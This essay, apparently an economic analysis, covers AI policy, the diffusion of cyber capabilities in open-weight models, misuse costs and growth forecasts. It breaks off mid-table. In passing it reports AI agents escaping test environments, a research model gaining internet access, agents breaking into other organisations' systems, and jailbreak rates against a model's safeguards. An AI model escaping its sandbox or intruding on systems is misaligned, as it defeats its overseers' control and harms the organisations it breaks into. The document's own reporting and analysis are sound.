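The American military's dispute with Anthropic began over the terms of a sale, when Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The majority accepted that a developer's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, another federal court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November.

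The dispute changes which AI the government adopts. It has little effect on the arrival date unless the lost business leaves Anthropic with much less money for research. But other developers may conclude from it that setting conditions on military use is costly, and their conclusion could matter more for security than the contract itself.

Military use has already shown how hard it is for people to supervise AI at speed. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-based Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had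 published no findings by late November. Whatever the cause, requiring a human to approve each strike protects people only if the human has time to check.

### Company pauses and the lawsuit

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, according to Axios. It paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

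Together the pauses lasted less than four weeks. Even if they delayed AGI by that long, which is unlikely because staff could do other work, the cost would be about 0.2 percent of GDP, assuming AGI raised growth to 5 percent. Rivals can also keep working while one company pauses. The pauses therefore barely changed the arrival date, but they showed that a leading developer can stop for a safety problem and restart.

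Public Citizen and other nonprofits sought a longer halt in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on November 12. They asked the court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit will not change AGI's arrival date or adoption until a court acts. An order to stop would delay AGI far more than any company's pause has, although developers in China would not have to obey it.

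## How fast dangerous capabilities spread

A court could stop American companies from training stronger models, but it couldn't remove the abilities that existing models have shown. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own, and gave only trusted defenders access. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) were warning in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that anyone could use GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.3 and judged it the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks.

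### What counts as misuse

Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues treat it separately from malfunctions, which nobody intends, and from systemic risks such as job losses.

A criminal who uses a model to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom is misusing it. If the hospital's own AI deletes patient records by mistake, that is an accident. The AI might also act against the wishes of its developer and user, for example by breaking into another hospital's system to finish a task. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents acted against their developers' wishes when they got out of their test environments.

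Keeping a model away from criminals prevents misuse but not accidents or disobedient AI, either of which can happen even on the first day a careful customer uses the model. All three become more likely as capabilities spread, because more people, some of them careless, can build and run powerful systems.

### Routes by which a capability spreads

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, as chips improve and algorithms need less computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a fall of almost three quarters a year. Running a model gets cheaper at a similar rate. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimates that work at the level of GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens (the pieces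 of text that models process) three years ago and costs about $0.40 now (Business Standard, *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*).

Once a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it, but they still need hardware that can run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

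People without such hardware can rent it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports what a long attack on a simulated company network cost at advertised prices. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, $1.19 with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about $85 with Anthropic's models. Companies that rent out open models could watch for misuse, but a group with its own chips would avoid that monitoring.

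Developers can also imitate a stronger model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this without permission. The companies treat it as a breach of their terms of service because the law on copyright in AI models is unsettled, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. A company can block suspicious customers, but rivals can still learn from the answers a closed model gives.

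Theft would be the fastest way for dangerous capabilities to spread. Pilz and colleagues list rival companies, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves of model parameters. A thief would get the full model at once, and defenders might not know about the theft.

Criminals can also misuse a closed model without copying it if they get past its safeguards. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Other techniques might still work on Claude.

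### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help everyone who trains models, including the leaders. Pilz and colleagues describe a model's performance as a function of the money invested in training it, and this function improves over time. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it, which they call the access effect. A given investment also yields higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

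Suppose a dangerous ability needs a $1 billion training run today and the cost falls by 75% each year. A company with $1 billion to spend has the ability now, a company with $50 million will have it in a little over two years, and a criminal group with $1 million will have it in about five. The leader stays ahead even as others gain the ability, because by the time the $50 million company has it, the leader's $1 billion will buy a model that would have cost $20 billion at the start.

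Leaders therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first, and they can use their better models for defence. Their lead has grown in some respects since 2023, because they have raised their spending faster than others and stopped publishing many of their methods. But the lead shrinks when an ability reaches a ceiling. Once a model can find every flaw in a program, for example, a better model can't find any more. Followers then catch up, which is dangerous only if the program's owners haven't repaired the flaws.

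In this example, defenders would have five years if the criminal group had to wait until costs fell enough for it to train the model itself. In practice they have months, because well-funded companies slightly behind the leader train similar models and give them away. How long defenders have depends mostly on what a few developers choose to publish.

### How far behind open models are

In December 2026, AI engineer Sebastian Raschka published one of the newest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka scores every model on one fixed version of an index and finds when a generally available closed model first scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind,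 and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

Epoch AI compared the best open model with the frontier on each day from January to May 2026 and averaged the results. Mozilla fitted a curve to METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. AISI, Lyptus Research (as reported by The Decoder) and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made separate estimates for cyber abilities. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks and compares the ones with public questions to the ones with private questions.

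| What the estimate covers | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | HeadTopics, on Raschka |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla |
| Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months | AISI |
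| Length of cyber tasks completed | 5.7 months | The Decoder, on Lyptus Research |
| Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that the shortest estimates of how far open models lag are too short. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, or accidentally train it on them, and the model then does worse on new questions.

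The size of the gap is clearer than how it is changing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so its later estimate of 4 to 7 months means open models are catching up. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*.

### Why one average lag can mislead

An average lag is a poor guide to when a specific dangerous ability will become public. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. Raschka also compares open models only with generally available closed ones, which leaves out models that companies give only to vetted customers because they consider them dangerous.

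Models with similar general scores can differ greatly in one ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of an American model from six months earlier, but its cyber ability matched that of one from only four months earlier. Kimi K3, by contrast, lagged more in cyber ability. It was about three months behind in general ability, but in a joint test by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the best models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because closed models refuse many requests about hacking, so a model trained on their outputs would have few examples to learn from.

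Dangerous abilities can also arrive in jumps. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Other developers may take much longer than usual to reproduce a jump, or they may do it quickly because they know it is possible. AISI says its lag estimates don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview, but Barry's lag estimate of six to seven months suggests it hadn't fully caught up.

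Reliability also matters. The joint test included a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten, and the best closed models in six or seven. Even with a one-in-ten chance per attempt, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the staff.

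What a model can do depends on how much its user spends on running it. Lyptus Research found that one OpenAI model could complete cyber tasks of about 3 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million. A well-funded group with an older model might therefore do more damage than an amateur with a newer one.

### The adaptation window

Defenders who need longer than the adaptation window to prepare for a dangerous ability are exposed for the difference:

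exposure = time defenders need − adaptation window.

If defenders need 12 months and the ability becomes public after 5, they are exposed for 7 months.

Defenders finish repairs at different times, so average exposure is a useful measure. Suppose they repair systems at a steady pace over the 12 months. When the ability becomes public, seven twelfths of the systems are still vulnerable, and that share falls to zero over the next seven months. The average system is therefore exposed for about two months (½ × 7 × 7/12). That would fall to about one month if the window were two months longer, or to about five weeks if defenders finished two months sooner. Small changes in the window or the repair time make a large difference because they reduce both the number of systems exposed and the length of exposure.

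The calculation assumes that defenders start on the first day, which requires them to know about the capability and preferably have access to it. Anthropic tried to provide both with Project Glasswing, in which trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared. This is the best evidence so far that a window can be useful. But after a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a patch, and millions of users have to install it.

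Epoch AI found a weakness at that last step. Firefox's developers publish security fixes shortly before users receive them, and anyone can read a fix to learn what was wrong. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Each fix therefore opens its own, much shorter window for attack, and the remedy is to deliver updates faster.

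### Building defences

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that society should use the time before a dangerous capability spreads widely to adapt to it. Any given capability gets cheaper to develop over time, so stopping its spread would require controlling more and more people. If the cost of training a model with that capability fell by three quarters each year, a rule covering training runs above a certain size would have to lower its threshold about a thousandfold in five years to keep covering the same capability. A rule that at first covered a few large companies would end up covering universities and hobbyists.

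Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay explains why they doubt that safeguards inside models can prevent misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but the company that delivers the email can see that the same message has gone to a million strangers. Such defences also work against criminals who don't use AI.

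The argument is strongest for software, because one repair can protect every copy of a program. It is weaker where defenders are poor or slow. A bank can repair its systems in weeks, but a small hospital may run equipment that nobody has updated in years, and an adaptation window won't help it without money and staff. Defenders also have to prepare for abilities they may not have seen. Pilz and colleagues warn that some abilities may favour attackers so strongly that even defenders with better models can't keep up.

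### Restricting access

Those who favour restrictions can reply that the adaptation window exists only because somebody restricted access. If Anthropic had published the parameters of Mythos Preview in April, defenders would have had no time to adapt. Toner's position depends on some delay, so the disagreement is in large part about how much longer governments and companies can extend it, and what the drawbacks would be.

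Restrictions block defenders as well as attackers. When attackers hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It responded to the attack with one of Z.ai's open models instead, according to @IT. Restrictions can also push customers towards the models that governments worry about. Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July that the American government's unpredictable approach to granting access to top American models was encouraging people to use Chinese ones.

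As a compromise, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to identify themselves before using the models most capable of attacking software. Registration lets in known defenders and keeps out most criminals, though small firms and volunteers who maintain free software may struggle to qualify.

Open-weight models are the harder case because most of the best ones are Chinese. In late July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House suggested that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. The chief executive of Nvidia, a chip designer, published a letter opposing curbs on open models, and by the end of that week 235 companies had signed it, including Google and OpenAI. Many of the signatories profit from open models, just as Anthropic profits from doubts about them. A ban on use by American companies would reduce Chinese developers' income but do little to prevent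 misuse, because criminals could still download the models.

Decisions in China probably matter more. In October the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The public can still comment on the draft. Its effect will depend on whether the final rules cover general models that are good at hacking, and whether publishing parameters online counts as an export.

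Chinese developers have also begun to restrict themselves. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason for such a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). In the example above, two more weeks would cut the average system's exposure by about 14 percent if defenders used the time. Z.ai also screens risky requests and monitors the model's work, but those protections don't apply when people run the model on their own machines.

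### Removing cyber skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to build the restriction into the model itself. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, it found material about hacking in the training text and practice tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed that material and kept the general programming material. Users can remove a filter or retrain a model to stop refusing, but neither step gives the model a skill it never learned.

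Moonshot then tested the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the precautions. The predecessor had scored 33 percent, according to The Next Web.

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had come out about 14 weeks earlier. At that pace, the filtering set the model back by two to four weeks, depending on how the improvement is measured. The model's hacking skill apparently comes mostly from its programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing more of the hacking skill would probably have made the model worse at ordinary work, including repairing software.

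The scores also don't show how long the reduction will last. Someone with the weights could train the model further on the missing material, which would cost far less than building a model from scratch. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard would allow it to publish a model as good at hacking as any closed one.

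### Biological misuse

The lag estimates provide little evidence about biology. AISI's estimate covers only cyber abilities, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about others. The evidence on biological weapons consists largely of the 2025 tests that could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is weaker evidence than showing that such help occurs, but it is a reasonable ground for caution when the possible harm is so large.

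The main reason to think the danger is smaller in biology than in software is that making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, while a cyberattack needs only a computer. @IT reports this argument as a reply to Anthropic's warnings about open models. More capable AI could reduce the need for expertise, but it can't supply the materials.

Defenders can copy a software fix to millions of machines within days, but a new medicine must be tested, manufactured and distributed. If a countermeasure took five years and a dangerous ability became public after one, people would be exposed for four years, and keeping the ability from the public for two more months would hardly help. Better AI may not help defenders much either, since Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable model might not easily find a cure for something that a weaker one had helped to design.

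This strengthens the case for restricting access in biology, but the restrictions need not apply only to AI models. Pilz and colleagues recommend controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would work whichever model was used. Limits on large training runs would miss some of the risk because specialised biological models can need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, needed about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3.

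### How misuse reduces output

Moll and Imas list the absence of destructive cyber incidents among their conditions for double-digit growth, but misuse could affect output in ways other than direct damage. The following illustrative figures are based on a US economy of $33.5 trillion in 2030.

An attack that stopped a tenth of the economy for a week would cost about $64 billion, or 0.2 percent of a year's GDP. The lasting loss would be smaller if businesses caught up afterwards, and larger if they lost data or equipment.

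Businesses and governments would also spend more on security, which is sensible but uses workers and machines that could have produced something else. If it took an extra 0.5 percent of the country's labour and capital, other output would fall by about 0.5 percent, cancelling most of the 0.7 percent productivity gain in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

Lost trust could cost more than either. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse can erode trust and slow adoption. In the middle scenario, firms use AI for 40 percent of the work it can affect. If a series of attacks made them cautious enough to use it for only 30 percent, the productivity gain would fall from about 3.2 to 2.4 percent. Each year until trust returned, the loss would be about $270 billion, over four times the cost of the one-week stoppage.

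Governments might respond with tighter rules, such as compulsory registration or a pause in training, and the cost would depend on what they restricted. Keeping the most dangerous cyber tools away from anonymous users would barely affect ordinary users such as accountants. Delaying AGI by a year would cost 3 to 13 percent of GDP by the earlier calculation, far more than any cyberattack on record. A badly designed response could therefore do more economic harm than the misuse that provoked it, unless it prevented something much worse.

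Existing estimates of the cost of cybercrime are too weak to check these illustrations. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but it counts only what victims report. The research publisher Cybersecurity Ventures projected that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion in 2025, about 9 percent of world output, by assuming that costs would grow 15 percent a year from an earlier estimate. Neither figure separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Security analyses by AI companies show that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Scams and fraud that use AI are also well documented, but Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on how common and severe such scams are remains limited.

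The economic cost of a biological catastrophe is even harder to estimate. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, the first year of the Covid pandemic. If AI misuse had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a shock of that size, the average loss would be 0.03 percent of output a year, far smaller than the gains in any of the scenarios. If the chance were 10 percent, the average loss would be 0.3 percent. Nobody has data that could show which probability is closer to the truth. Neither estimate includes the deaths such a catastrophe would cause.

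## How the four uncertainties combine

The four uncertainties multiply one another's effects, so the same change in one can matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on the others. For example, a cyberattack that frightened firms away from AI would cost the economy little if AI were barely useful, but a great deal if AGI had already arrived.

### Crossing the scenarios

In the TFP formula, the arrival date of AGI mainly affects how many tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each, while firms and governments decide how much of that work AI actually does. One can therefore combine AI's abilities in one scenario from Korinek and colleagues with its adoption in another.

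In the table, "modest AI" affects 20 percent of tasks with a gain of 0.30, and "extreme AI" affects 50 percent with a gain of 0.80. Each cell is the rise in TFP by 2030.

| | Firms use AI for 20% of suitable work | Firms use AI for 60% of suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| Modest AI | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Extreme AI | 4.8% | 14.4% |

The 4.8 percent, for example, is 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80.

Better AI alone adds 4.1 percentage points to the modest result, and wider adoption alone adds 1.4. Together they add 13.7, so about 60 percent of the increase comes from having both at once. Nobody can say what share of the gain depends on AI progress, because better AI adds 4.1 points if firms are slow to use it and 12.2 if they are quick.

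Ordinary differences of opinion can produce a very wide range in the same way. In Korinek and colleagues' survey of American adults, the middle half of the answers put AI's reach in 2030 at 20 to 59 percent of all work, the share of that work people would do with AI at 22 to 61 percent, and the gain per task at 0.09 to 1.02. These are ordinary answers, since a quarter of respondents went beyond each end of each range. But the low answers multiply to a TFP gain of 0.2 percent and the high ones to 22 percent, more than 90 times as much. Few people gave high answers throughout, and Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

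### A compute ceiling and a loss from misuse

The formula leaves out compute limits and misuse, but rough versions of both are easy to add. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all the work in the country (60 percent of 50 percent). Suppose, for illustration, that there are only enough chips for AI to do 15 percent, that a series of attacks makes firms cut their use of AI by a quarter, and that extra security takes up 0.5 percent of the country's labour and capital.

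| | Neither | Compute ceiling | Misuse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest AI, modest adoption | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Modest AI, extreme adoption | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Extreme AI, modest adoption | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Extreme AI, extreme adoption | 14.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% | 6.7% |

The ceiling matters only in the last row, because AI does 12 percent of all work or less in the others. The chip shortage halves the gain if adoption is fast, but someone who expects slow adoption can reasonably ignore it. Similarly, in Sytsma's RAND simulation, a ban on autonomous agents caused little economic loss when hardware was scarce.

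Misuse eliminates the whole gain in the first row and reduces it by 4.1 points in the last, where the gain is larger. If chips are also scarce, misuse reduces the gain in the last row by only half a point. Caution lowers the share of the country's work for which firms want AI from 30 percent to 22.5 percent, but that is still more than the chips can handle, so other firms use the capacity that cautious firms give up.

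The ceiling would probably hold back TFP less than the table suggests, because firms would use scarce chips for the most valuable work. If gains across tasks were spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.2, and the chips went to the half with the largest gains, the average gain would rise from 0.8 to 1.0, and TFP would rise by 9 percent instead of 7.2.

### Feedbacks between the uncertainties

The uncertainties affect one another, which changes the average outcome even if the odds of each stay the same. The calculation so far treats them as independent. Suppose AI and adoption each have an even chance of being modest or extreme. If the two are independent, the four cells of the first table are equally likely and the average gain is 5.5 percent. If extreme AI always comes with extreme adoption, the average is 7.6 percent. If extreme AI always comes with modest adoption, the average is 3.5 percent.

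The best-documented feedback is that the prospect of very capable AI attracts investment. Capital spending by the five big data centre companies is on course to double in 2026. In the extreme scenario, the net return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent a year, which would attract more investment. Investment responds more strongly in Wachter and Wachter's model. As Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* explains, the companies in it can raise any amount of money without offering investors a higher return, so their spending depends only on the size of the boom they expect. Average growth rises from 2 to 7 percent. The actual spending doesn't prove that managers expect AGI, since they might expect only a much better product to sell.

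More investment should in turn make AGI arrive sooner, because training and research both need chips. There is good evidence for this from the past decade, when larger training runs generally produced better models. The evidence from the past year is disputed, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up.

These two feedbacks form a loop. Suppose good news brings the expected date of AGI forward by a year, and companies respond by spending enough to bring it forward another three months. If each further response is a quarter of the one before, the date moves by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 1.33 years in all. The loop can also delay AGI, so the fall in AI shares this autumn could push the date back and then seem justified by the delay. But the loop works slowly because new data centres take about two years to build. If AGI is only a year away,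 extra spending now would do little to hasten it.

An early AGI would also leave less time to prepare. The adaptation window for any one ability depends on how far followers trail the leader, which may not change when progress speeds up, but dangerous abilities would arrive closer together. If defenders need 12 months to deal with each ability and a new one appears every three months, they will be dealing with four at once. The main evidence comes from cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 appeared only about four months after Mythos Preview. A late arrival doesn't guarantee better preparation, though. The UK government warns that slow progress could make institutions more likely to be surprised by a later breakthrough.

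In 2026, several incidents led to tighter rules. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models after one gained limited internet access, and the European Commission is preparing investigations after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. So far the effect on output has been tiny. Incidents can also help adoption in the longer run if they lead to safety work that makes people trust AI, as happens in one of the UK government's scenarios.

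Strict rules in one country could also move activity to another. There are some signs of this among users, such as the customers who turned to Chinese models when access to American ones became unpredictable. Training would be harder to move, because almost three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States and a developer that left would struggle to find enough chips. In the short run, I expect a strict American rule would slow the leading companies more than it would drive them abroad. A strict rule in a small country would mostly cause that country to lose access to the newest products.

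### The GATE model

A few economic models include some of these feedbacks. *GATE* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI, describes one that joins investment, compute, automation and growth in a single simulation of the world economy.

In the simulation, spending on AI pays for chips, chip factories, data centres and research into better hardware and software. These determine the stock of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. More effective compute for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and more for inference increases the number of digital workers available for each of those tasks. Digital workers, human workers and ordinary capital produce the world's output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

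GATE also includes several features that slow growth. Expanding the stock of chips or other capital quickly costs extra, energy and physical limits constrain computing, and users can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Tasks are also bottlenecks for one another. Epoch AI sets the strength of this effect with a parameter of −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1 ÷ 1.65, or about 0.6. Bottlenecks are therefore slightly weaker than in Korinek and colleagues' model, where the elasticity is 0.5.

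Under the default settings of Epoch AI's model, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Epoch AI also ran the model with three assumptions that should slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see an even chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never find other tasks to do. With all three, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

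These results are closer to the Anthropic paper's than they look. In that paper's extreme scenario, AI takes over about 27 percent of labour tasks and the American economy grows by 15 percent a year. The models differ much more on timing. GATE's default run had the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI itself considers extremely unlikely.

The timing is so early because GATE assumes an imaginary planner who knows exactly how AI will develop and chooses the spending that gives people the most consumption over time. This planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output, whereas the five big data centre companies spent $381 billion. The reasoning behind the larger figure is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so spending half of that once to automate their jobs sooner could be worthwhile. When the model includes limits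 on how much value developers capture and uncertainty among investors, the optimal spending is still about 15 percent of world output.

Epoch AI offers several explanations for the gap, including fear of future taxes or regulation, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and the possibility that GATE is wrong in ways that investors can see. It concludes that the world may be investing too little. I think the gap has more to do with GATE's planner, who is certain about AI, has no competitors and doesn't need to raise money. GATE's growth depends on spending that hasn't happened, so its dates are not much use. Its relationship between automation and growth is more informative.

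Critics attack that relationship from both sides. Sceptics object that GATE counts a task as automated as soon as AI can do it, with no delay while businesses adopt it, and that it treats physical work as no harder to automate than office work. Its list of tasks is also fixed, so people never get new ones, and it measures AI inputs only by compute, ignoring shortages of data. Some AI researchers think GATE is too cautious because AI in the model can't improve its own software very rapidly without more chips. The model also leaves out productivity gains in the rest of the economy. Epoch AI itself concludes that people who are nearly certain that explosive growth will happen, or nearly certain that it won't, are overconfident.

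GATE links the arrival date to the hardware build-out, but none of its three parts includes misuse, and it assumes that most obstacles to adoption don't exist. A high growth figure from GATE is therefore closer to the bottom right cell of the first table than to an average of all four cells.

### A survey that asked people to combine them

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, Ezra Karger and his co-authors asked people to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming that AI had progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. Respondents had to combine the uncertainties themselves.

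In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The rapid scenario goes further than AGI as defined here because it includes capable robots.

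The answers came from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. The researchers had invited 4,866 experts, so the expert sample is small and self-selected. It included too many junior and European economists, but giving underrepresented groups more weight changed the results little.

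On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent probability, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 percent and the public gave it 18.1 percent.

| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
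| GDP growth a year, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Even with superhuman AI and robots, no group's median came near double digits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the economists' reasons included slow and uneven adoption, shortages of chips and energy, an ageing population and political instability. Some also mentioned the danger of war or social collapse. In effect, they combined highly capable AI with unfavourable assumptions about everything else.

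In two of the survey's less noticed questions, economists gave forecasts for rapid AI progress. They expected AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours by 2030, not far below the 30 percent of work that AI does in the extreme scenario. They also expected TFP to grow by 2.0 percent a year over the five years, about one point faster than it does now, which would add about 5 percent to TFP over the period. By the TFP formula, the gain per task would then be 0.05 ÷ (0.6 × 0.24), or about 0.35, which is what Korinek and colleagues estimate for AI today. The economists' answers therefore imply AI that outperforms people but saves about as much per task as today's AI.

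Timing explains part of this oddity. The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, while the growth figure is an average for the years before then, when AI would have been weaker. The two medians also come from separate questions, and an hour worked with some help from AI isn't the same as a task done with AI. But the economists' median growth forecast for 2045–49 is still only 3.5 percent, even though growth would have had two decades to catch up. The researchers suggest that the historical charts in the survey may have drawn answers towards past growth rates.

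### Forecasts of policies

Respondents also estimated the effects of six policies, and the economists expected none of them to raise GDP growth in 2030 by more than 0.3 percentage points. They expected the largest effect from a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which would spend 0.4 percent of GDP a year on research and infrastructure. That is about $120 billion, less than a sixth of what the five big data centre companies are spending this year, so a small effect is plausible. The economists thought a tax on the electricity used by large AI data centres would have no effect on growth.

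Economists most favoured help with retraining, which 72 percent supported. They expected it to bring an extra 1 percent of adults into the labour force if AI progress is rapid. They expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to take 2 percent of adults out of the labour force. Economists and the public disagreed most about a government job guarantee, which 57 percent of the public but only 14 percent of economists supported. None of the six policies dealt with misuse, the licensing of professions or limits on training AI, so the survey provides little evidence about the rules most likely to affect the arrival date or adoption.

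### What the forecasters disagree about

People might expect different growth because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve or about what better AI would do. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The survey tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread.

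| Source of variance in forecasts of GDP growth to 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
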